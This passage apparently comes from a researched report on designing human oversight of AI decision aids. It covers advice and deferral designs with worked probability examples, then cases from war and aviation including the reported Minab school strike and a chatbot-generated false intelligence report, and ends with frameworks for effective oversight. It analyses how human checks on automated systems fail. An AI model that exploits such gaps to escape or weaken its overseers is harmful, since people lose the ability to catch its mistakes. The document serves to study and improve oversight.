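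In the last block, the researchers also paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the low scores. The participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer had the same mismatched recordings, and their initial answers were no less accurate than in earlier blocks. Their accuracy fell only after they saw the AI's answer, so they must have abandoned correct answers they had just given.

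Given what the researchers had told them, this wasn't unreasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is the one who is right are

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.20}{0.04 \times 0.80} = 6 \text{ to } 1$$

Writing an answer down first doesn't change those odds. It helps only if the disagreement makes the doctor look for more evidence, and here the only evidence was the same recording.

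How often the doctor and the AI disagreed was much more informative than any single disagreement. The doctor in this example should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about two cases out of ten, and with an AI that is always wrong in about eight. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly. Software could have counted the disagreements for the group that answered first, since it had both the participant's and the AI's answer for every recording. A design that fails to improve individual decisions may therefore still help detect that a system has broken.

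The researchers made the AI fail far more abruptly than most real systems would, and participants had no patient to examine. Answering before seeing the AI's advice might work better for a doctor who can order another test when the AI's answer differs, though it always takes some extra time.

### Letting the AI decide some cases

With every design so far, a person still handles every case. Deferral divides the cases instead. For a case with features $x$, the best division gives the decision to the person when

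$$E[L_{\text{person}} \mid x] + t < E[L_{\text{AI}} \mid x]$$

where $L$ is the loss from a wrong decision and $t$ is the cost of the person's time. The loss can count a missed cancer as far worse than a false alarm.

The beer reviews show how the rule works. The AI was wrong on 4% of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and 28% of the other 25, while people were wrong on 18% of all 50. If human time doesn't count and people are also wrong on 18% of the second group, the AI should decide the first group and a person the second. On average, the AI would get 24 right and the person 20.5, or 89% overall. That matches the accuracy of people who saw every review with the AI's advice, and it takes half the human work.

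But people may well be worse than average on the reviews that are difficult for the AI. If they are wrong on more than 28% of those, the AI should decide them too. The developer therefore needs to know people's error rate for each kind of case. Neither their overall accuracy nor a comparison of their confidence with the AI's is a safe substitute, and the comparison failed in the study by Shi and colleagues.

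People's error rates can also change after deployment, partly because of the deferral itself. Suppose an AI makes three mistakes on 60 of 100 cases and defers the other 40, on which it would have made 12, to a person. If the person has a 20% error rate, they make eight mistakes, and the total falls from 15 to 11. If staff shortages lengthen the queue and the person's error rate rises to 35%, the total is 17, which is more than the AI would have made alone. The deferral rule has to account for how many cases people can handle well, and it should send them the cases where their judgement helps most.

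The person also sees only difficult or suspicious cases, so error rates measured on the usual mix of cases may no longer apply. Radiologists used to seeing mostly healthy women might become more tired, or might start to expect disease and raise more false alarms. But they would no longer have to stay alert through long runs of normal scans, which people do badly.

Breast screening offers the best evidence that dividing work this way can be practical. The Swedish trial cut readings by 44% without a clear loss of safety, though a person still looked at every image. In Germany, not reading the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal would have saved much of the work but missed 20 cancers.

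The main weakness of full deferral, as those 20 cancers illustrate, is that no one is there to catch a mistake on a case the AI decides alone. A hospital also stops learning how well its doctors would have done on those cases. It can limit both problems by sending a random sample of them to a doctor anyway, but this uses up some of the time saved.

### Separate answers and a tie-breaker

Another way to avoid relying on people's judgement of advice is to give them none. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

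Suppose each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI with probability $p_A$, and all mistakes are independent. The final decision is right in three situations: the first person and the AI are both right, or only the first person is right and the second person agrees, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. Adding these gives

$$\text{Accuracy} = p_H p_A + p_H(1-p_A)p_H + (1-p_H)p_A p_H$$

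which simplifies to

$$\text{Accuracy} = p_H^2 + 2p_H(1-p_H)p_A$$

This is the accuracy of a majority vote between two people and the AI. The procedure saves work by calling the second person only when their vote could change the result.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A second person decides the cases where the first person and the AI disagree. In 100 cases, the first person and the AI are both right on 72. Only the first person is right on 8, and the second person confirms 6.4 of those. Only the AI is right on 18, and the second person confirms 14.4 of those. The total is 92.8 correct decisions, more than a person or the AI would make alone, and the second person reviews 26 cases.

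The final answer differs from the AI's only when both people vote against it. The procedure therefore beats the AI when the two people outvote it more often when it is wrong than when it is right:

$$p_H^2(1-p_A) > (1-p_H)^2 p_A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p_A}{1-p_A} < \left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2$$

At 80% accuracy, a person's odds of being right are 4 to 1. The two people would then overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly only if its odds of being right are below 16 to 1, which means an accuracy below about 94%.

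Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary advice, using more than 41,000 recorded decisions in ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. Using separate answers gave higher accuracy in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the interval includes zero in four of them. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Compared with advice that included explanations, the procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

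Using a second person helped when the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice switched to it 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person chose the right answer 47% of the time, while people who received the advice kept their right answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in more of these disagreements, so using a second person led to more correct decisions overall.

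On cases where the AI was wrong, separate answers were 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. This weakness is inherent in the procedure, because only one of the two people has to be right when the AI is right, but both do when it is wrong. In the example above, where a person alone is right 80% of the time, the procedure gets the right answer on 96% of the cases the AI gets right and 64% of those it gets wrong.

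The AI was right in 77% of the cases in these datasets, and in those cases the procedure gained 10.4 points over advice. When the gain and the loss are weighted by how often each occurs, the procedure's advantage disappears if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong are about three times as harmful as other mistakes. That could easily happen if the AI tends to miss a rare but deadly disease. A hospital should weigh the gain against the loss for its own system before adopting the procedure based on its average result.

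The second person's accuracy rates of 71% and 47% also show that mistakes weren't independent, because the two rates would otherwise have been equal. Replacing 80% with these rates in the earlier example lowers the total from 92.8 to 88.5. That is still better than advice, which would give about 84.5 at the acceptance rates in these datasets, but slightly worse than the AI alone.

The procedure's main drawback is that it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (The lowest rate is 22% in the paper's results section but 20% in its discussion and supplementary data.) Part of the improvement may come simply from having another person, since advice went to one person at a time. A fairer test would give both designs the same amount of staff time.

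The researchers simulated the procedure by combining answers that people had already given. In a real clinic, the second person would know that being called meant there was a disagreement, and might look harder or guess the AI's answer. When the second person was among the most accurate third, weak performers did 17 points better than with AI advice, but when the second person was from the least accurate third, the procedure did slightly worse than advice. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors answer first and call senior doctors only when a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

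The procedure also has the first person work unaided, which gives them regular practice and gives the hospital a record of unaided answers that it would otherwise lack.

### Help without a recommendation

A system can also help with parts of the work and leave the answer to the person. It might find the relevant lines in a long medical record, point out a test nobody has ordered, or look for problems in a plan the doctor has already written. The person can usually check this help quickly, and can accept it without giving up their own answer.

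In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists benefited more reliably from the patient's history than from the AI's prediction. This suggests that a system that retrieves missing facts could help more than one that interprets an image the radiologist can already see, but the researchers supplied the history and didn't test a retrieval system. Penda's AI Consult and the German safety net both reviewed clinicians' own work and seem to have caught errors.

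The last two systems expressed a view about the right decision, so they only partly avoided recommendations. Their timing may have mattered more. Both let the person work first and then raised a specific objection the person could check. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, the AI offered only "normal" or "abnormal".

This kind of help suits decisions that have no single right answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied how clinicians use AI information when treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often give sepsis patients fluids to raise their blood pressure. In one of the study's cases, a woman in her eighties might need a ventilator if she received more fluid, and her original doctor had given her drugs to remove fluid. In another, the patient's low blood pressure could have come from sepsis, liver failure or both. A recommended dose would not address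 the questions on which these decisions depend.

The researchers gave clinicians eight kinds of cue and found that different kinds tended to influence different steps of the decision. Clinicians described their plans in their own words, so the study is better evidence about how the cues affect their reasoning than about whether the cues would improve patient outcomes.

Such help is also harder to evaluate, because advice that covers only part of a treatment plan has no obvious score of its own. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised experiment, estimated the result of always following the AI from the quality of unaided clinicians' decisions that happened to agree with it. Without an estimate like this, researchers can't tell whether clinicians who see the advice do better or worse than they would by always following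 it.

A system that gives no recommendation still influences the decision. Someone has to choose which facts it retrieves, and a summary that omits an awkward test result can mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong diagnosis. When a system flags problems, users may also take the absence of a flag as approval. About a third of the visits that ended with Penda's green mark contained a treatment error, so an officer who took the mark as approval would often have stopped looking too soon.

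Developers who want a person to make the judgement also have to measure how much of it the system leaves to that person. On one of the datasets Shi and colleagues used, splitting up the task left people almost nothing to fill in.

### Matching the design to the decision

Few of these designs have been compared directly with one another, so the matches below rest partly on how each one works.

| Conditions | Design that fits | What could defeat it |
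|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer is much quicker than finding it | Advice with evidence the user can verify | Users who don't check, and reports that nothing is wrong |
| The AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and people do well where it is unsure | Confidence display | Confident mistakes |
| People can gather more evidence after a disagreement | Answering before seeing the advice | An inflated claim about the AI's accuracy |
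| Error rates for people and the AI are known for each kind of case, and staffing is stable | Deferral | A growing queue, or new kinds of error on cases nobody sees |
| A skilled second person is available, and people and the AI make different mistakes | Separate answers with a tie-breaker | Very costly errors on the cases the AI gets wrong |
| The decision depends on scattered facts or has several acceptable answers | Retrieving evidence, flagging omissions or criticising the person's plan | Missing facts, and silence that users take for approval |

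## What has happened when people were formally in charge in war and aviation?

Each of those designs depends on someone having the time and information to use it. Accident investigations can show in detail what happens when people lack either. Official inquiries have reported on the older cases below. Most of the detail on the recent ones comes from journalists relying on unnamed officials.

### Approving a label: the Patriot shootings

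On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at those it classifies as threats.

According to the account that the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry published in 2004, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when an unidentified object appeared, heading towards them. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

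The error could have been caught at several points. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the object as the Tornado's flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

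Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system and criticised its operating procedure, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in this war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

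Those numbers make even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would give 41 false "missile" labels and nine true ones, so the label would be wrong more than four times out of five. A crew trained to trust the label would have no reason to expect so many errors.

The Tornado's failed identification signal was the crew's main independent check on the label. Almost everything else they could consult came from the same radar and software that had produced the label. Thinking harder would probably not have helped them, but waiting might have, because the radar would have supplied new information.

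### Taking back control: Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus's controls switched to a mode that no longer protected it from stalling, which is when the wings lose lift. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude.

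The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight in its 2012 final report. The aircraft was still capable of normal flight when the autopilot disconnected, and the speed readings recovered within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and began to stall in less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet the crew never identified the stall.

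The warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid, and lowering the nose, the correct response, could make it start again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there.

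A person who approves a machine's classification needs evidence from another source and enough time to judge whether the classification is right. A person who takes back control has to do the job themselves, often with the faded skills that Bainbridge warned about. More practice at flying by hand might have saved Flight 447, but the Patriot crew's problem was a false label that they had little means of checking.

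### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In March, the Pentagon had announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command responsible, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. The Pentagon has published no findings.

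A Bloomberg investigation, also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives the fullest account of how the mistake happened. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry. Other articles, such as The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, largely repeat Bloomberg's findings, so they add little independent confirmation.

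The officials describe several missed chances to correct the record. Some further details below come from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of earlier press reports.

| Stage | What someone could have noticed | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the military base, and later a football pitch and play markings | The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
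| 2019 | An analyst did notice changes at the site | The analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database |
| Preparing the target | Recent satellite images would have shown the school | Officials used images that were about seven years old |
| Checking the intelligence | An optional review could have tested whether the record was accurate | It is unclear whether anyone requested the review |
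| Finalising the strikes | Civilian-harm specialists could have investigated who used the site | None of them reviewed it |

Much of the dispute concerns Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff select targets and plan strikes. The officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why.

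Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They argued that the compound had probably been on a target list for years and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a former senior defence official also warned against assuming that Maven had nominated the school.

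These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People had classified the site years earlier, and the outdated classification then passed through the software. None of the accounts describes Maven itself misidentifying a school as a naval base. It is unclear whether staff checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. If so, they mistook the lack of a warning for approval, as an officer at Penda Health would by relying on AI Consult's green mark. The officials' account makes this plausible, but the public can't examine the evidence behind it.

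Time pressure is part of the explanation, but the US had almost nine years to correct the record, compared with the Patriot crew's single minute. Even in the final days, more staff could have made a real check possible. Spending an hour reviewing each of 1,000 targets would take ten people 100 hours each, but it would take one person about six months of full-time work. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and officials had also decided not to involve such specialists in planning.

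Additional reviewers might also have missed the school if they had used the same images. Albergotti's sources said that people looking at outdated pictures would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But an internet search could have turned up the school. A second approval is useful mainly when the second person has different information or a good reason to question the first person's.

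After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. No data is publicly available on how many they miss. The change could prevent another strike like Minab, but it could also make people more likely to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike.

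The Pentagon may not publish the results of its inquiry until after the November midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (mid-October 2026) cites unnamed sources who say top officials want to delay the report until then. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, although other officials have for months described it as nearly complete. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress include measures to force the report's release.

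Lawmakers have also asked whether a human verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. The head of Central Command has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A human may well have made the final decision at Minab, but a signature on the strike order wouldn't show whether anyone had checked that the building was still part of the base.

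### The Chinese ship

Unlike the reported error at Minab, which began with a human classification, an error in a second case from the same war reportedly began with a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

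Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the reported sequence:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report.
4. Other military officials received the report and treated it as ordinary intelligence.
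5. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake.

The analyst was best placed to catch the error early, by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest and the intercepts. Officials who read the finished report had a harder task because it looked like any other intelligence report, and they apparently didn't know at first that a chatbot had helped write it. Using AI for the final draft may have made a weak conclusion look as though an analyst had properly established it.

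A label disclosing the use of AI might have prompted an earlier check, but the original manifest would have been more useful. Readers also needed to know which claims came from the manifest, which came from intercepted signals, and which the chatbot had inferred. Without that information, a commander would have to trust the report or ask someone to redo the analysis.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. This may be right, but the public account doesn't establish how carefully the analyst checked the chatbot's work. Checking the evidence and misunderstanding it would be a different mistake from not checking it.

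CNN relied on four anonymous sources. It couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the special operations command didn't respond to its questions. Articles such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it.

People stopped this operation, so the case gives some support to human review. But the review came when aircraft were already flying, and nobody has explained what prompted it, so it might have depended on luck. A routine requirement to trace important claims to their sources would be more reassuring.

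### The dispute over Lavender

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli military system, concern far more frequent decisions. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that Lavender marked Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that staff sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male, and that the military knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

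The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military rules.

The two sides disagree about both the software and the human check. A written rule requiring independent examination wouldn't settle the matter, because officers could ignore it under pressure. Outsiders also can't verify the alleged 20-second reviews from interviews alone. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, which evidence they opened and how often they rejected a name would be much better evidence. Without them, the Lavender case is a serious allegation of nominal human control, but a weaker case study than the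 Patriot shootings.

### Why cases don't give error rates

A well-documented case can show how a failure happened and which checks didn't work, but not how often such failures happen. More than 1,000 targets were hit on the first day of the Iran war, but there is no public count of how many others were based on outdated intelligence. CNN found one false report about a ship, and nobody outside the military knows how many similar reports officials corrected quietly or never noticed.

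In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that an apparent American missile launch was a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. His decision shows that a person can stop a dangerous machine error, but not how often officers in his position would do so.

We also usually can't tell from individual cases whether people would have done better without the machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. The Decoder reports that US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Planners without Maven could have attacked the school using the same bad record.

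They might, however, have attacked fewer places. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

$$\text{Mistakes} = \text{targets struck} \times \text{error rate per target}$$

Suppose software cuts a military's rate of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1%, but also lets it hit 1,000 targets instead of 100. Mistaken strikes would rise from two to ten. AI could therefore make each strike more accurate while faster targeting kills more civilians by mistake.

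Investigators can sometimes compare an accident with similar incidents. For Flight 447, the BEA examined 13 earlier incidents in which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings. Those crews kept control. This makes it hard to argue that the failed sensors made the crash inevitable, though the comparison is imperfect because weather and crews differed.

### When machines plan faster than officers

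Experiments can provide the comparison that most cases lack. The US Air Force tested people and six AI systems on planning problems such as organising air strikes, redirecting aircraft to another base and protecting a damaged warship. The Lithuanian news site diena.lt, summarising specialist coverage, reports that judges found 48% of the people's options acceptable and 90% of the machines'. People took about 19 minutes and the machines a small fraction of that.

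The conditions favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible for the experiment, said that it deliberately put people under stress and tight deadlines. Some were working outside their expertise, and the least experienced had two years of training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received a 20-page brief containing the commander's aims and technical tables, which people had to absorb quickly but the software could retain and process in full.

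The result still has some value. War also involves stress, deadlines and unfamiliar problems, and an officer might benefit from a program that can read technical tables quickly. But the 42-point difference doesn't measure how much better machines are at planning in general, because experienced officers working on familiar problems could have done much better.

The comparison also doesn't include results for commanders working with the machine. In practice, a commander would probably choose among the machine's plans, and the reported results don't show how well commanders spot the unacceptable ones. If 90% of the plans are acceptable but the commander can't tell which and picks one at random, there is a 10% chance of choosing a bad one. A longer list could make the choice harder by leaving less time to examine each plan.

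### Would medics hand over the decision?

In a British and American trial at two British military sites in October 2025, researchers studied when military medics would let someone else decide which casualties to treat first. The trial used methods from In the Moment, a research programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the trial.

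The researchers first used desktop exercises and virtual reality to measure participants' priorities, such as whether a medic would treat an injured attacker before the victim, or favour a soldier from a similar military background when injuries were comparable. They then used AI to simulate the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or differed from them. Participants reviewed those decisions and chose whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI.

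The trial's scenarios were designed to have no correct answer, so the trial can't measure whether the AI made good triage decisions. Dstl's announcement gives no results. Even a strong preference for the matching AI would show only that participants were more willing to delegate to it. Participants also didn't know it was a machine, so they might have chosen differently in the field.

Matching an AI to a person's priorities could be useful when reasonable medics disagree about values. A medic might be more comfortable delegating to a system that weighs a patient's future quality of life as they do. But agreement can also hide a fault, since a medic who unfairly favours soldiers from their own side may trust an AI more because it has the same bias.

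Delegation could still save lives by allowing a small team to assess more casualties. Dstl hopes for this benefit, but testing it would require measuring outcomes such as how quickly patients receive treatment and how many survive, not just whether medics are willing to hand over the decision.

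## What does a person need in order to control the decision?

The Patriot crew had the authority to hold their fire but lacked the time and evidence to use it well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what else a person in that position needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if they have:

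- causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or what happens as a result
- epistemic access, meaning they know enough to see that something is going wrong and what would prevent it
- self-control, meaning they can choose an action and carry it out, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or whose job is too dull to hold their attention
- fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk and have no stronger interest in something else

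The definition is deliberately vague about how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. Under this definition, someone knows enough if they know enough to achieve the aims of oversight. The practical drawback is that a hospital can't tell from a job description whether its doctors qualify. It has to look at what they can see, how long they have to decide, what they know how to do, what happens to them if they refuse, and whether refusing changes anything.

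### Information that could show the system is wrong

To catch a mistake, a person needs evidence that can be right when the system is wrong. Hotline workers in Allegheny County had the caller's account, while the doctors in the heart-sound trial had only the same recording the AI had assessed.

People also have to look at the evidence. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on it, depending on the study. Those who did had generally not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake, and people who had never seen the aid fail were the least inclined to check. Only a minority of those who checked all the relevant readings acted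 on the wrong diagnosis.

In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some people looked at readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Some of them discounted the readings, and others apparently didn't take them in. A record of which screens a reviewer opened therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about what was on them.

### Enough time

Suppose an AI system makes 2,000 recommendations a day, and ten reviewers work eight hours each. Before breaks, the time for each recommendation is

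$$\frac{10 \times 8 \times 60}{2{,}000} = 2.4 \text{ minutes}$$

If a proper review takes ten minutes, they can review 480 of the 2,000. Reviewing all of them would take 42 people.

The organisation might instead ask reviewers to look at every recommendation for one minute and review anything suspicious for ten. The quick looks use 2,000 of the 4,800 available minutes, which leaves time for 280 full reviews. Suppose 100 of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers flag 90 of them as suspicious, along with 190 of the 1,900 that are right. There is then just enough time to review all 280 suspicious cases. But if each reviewer spends 90 minutes a day on breaks and other work, there is time for only 190 full reviews, and about a third of the suspicious cases don't get one.

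A split-second review can be enough when the danger is plain to see. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a worker who hits the stop button just before a factory robot injures someone. When the evidence is in a long medical record or a set of satellite images, reviewers need at least enough time to examine it, and before buying the system, a manager can work out whether they will have that time.

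### Competence and freedom to refuse

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as a means to the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to notice a problem and respond correctly. Competence requires knowledge of the task, which may fade if the machine does most of the work, and knowledge of how the system fails. Training can teach people some of the ways the system fails by showing them its errors, which they rarely see in daily use if the system is reliable.

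A competent reviewer may still accept bad advice if rejecting it is too burdensome. Suppose each override requires a 15-minute report. At 2.4 minutes per case, one override takes the time needed for six other cases, so a reviewer with a full queue has a reason to let doubtful recommendations through. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may not override a system if they expect the override to be hard to justify. An organisation could make the burden of accepting and overriding more equal by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system.

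Conflicting duties can have the same effect as a penalty. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness by the AI and also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager has a reason not to correct it. A doctor who has to check an AI's recommendations and also shorten the waiting list is in a similar position.

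A person needs a job that is worth doing properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research into work design, argues that motivating and satisfying work could make people more likely to have the right intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn that in a badly designed job, people may stop trying to follow what the system is doing, or override it just to feel needed.

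### Power over the outcome, at the time or beforehand

Some controls have no effect. A stop button may be broken, or an organisation may ignore reviewers' objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as stopping an entire production line.

However, a person doesn't have to approve every action to have control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions, tracking and tracing, that apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines.

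Tracking means that the system responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter, and would have behaved differently if those had been different. For example, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that hits only soldiers because no children happen to be nearby doesn't meet the tracking condition. It must also not attack when children are there.

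Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Even if everyone means well, nobody is in a position to prevent the mistake. The reports about Maven suggest a similar gap in responsibility for catching outdated intelligence.

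These conditions let people exercise control in advance, which is the only way to control a machine that acts faster than they can follow. Pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. They can still have control if they know when to overrule the system and someone has checked beforehand that it lets them. Similarly, if a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers could keep it under control by giving it a separate lane.

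The people who set those limits need information, time and competence too. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its accuracy, the civilians nearby, its ability to comply with the law, the risk of an enemy taking it over, its operators' training and whether staff could switch it off immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this just because a procedure requires it.

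A person can have control in this sense and still make a bad decision. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

### Which part of the work the machine does

How hard the person's job is depends partly on how much of the work they have handed over to the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages and treats the degree of automation at each stage as a separate choice. The hospital example below is only an illustration.

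| Stage | What the machine does for a patient who may have sepsis | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects blood pressure, temperature and test results | Works out what is wrong and what to do |
| Analysing it | Warns that sepsis is likely | Chooses the treatment |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a volume of fluid | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Executing it | Runs the pump | Notices problems and intervenes |

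Automating the later stages tends to help more when the machine works and do more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them combined 18 studies. It used a scale on which +1 means performance always rises with more automation and −1 means it always falls. The average was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown.

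Six of the studies compared a machine that only supplied or analysed information with one that also helped to choose or carry out actions. In these six, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. This is weaker evidence for leaving the choice to a person than it appears, because the researchers singled out these studies after seeing the data, and few of the six tested what happened after a breakdown.

In a study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, one aid showed pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action. Pilots followed the recommendation even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit.

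Manzey and colleagues' own results are a reason not to expect too much from limiting an aid to analysis. They gave 56 engineering students the life-support task with no aid or with one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second added a list of repairs, and the third made the repairs once the student agreed. Only students with the third aid had trouble returning to manual control. But wrong diagnoses misled students with all three aids, because someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis will usually choose the wrong repair.

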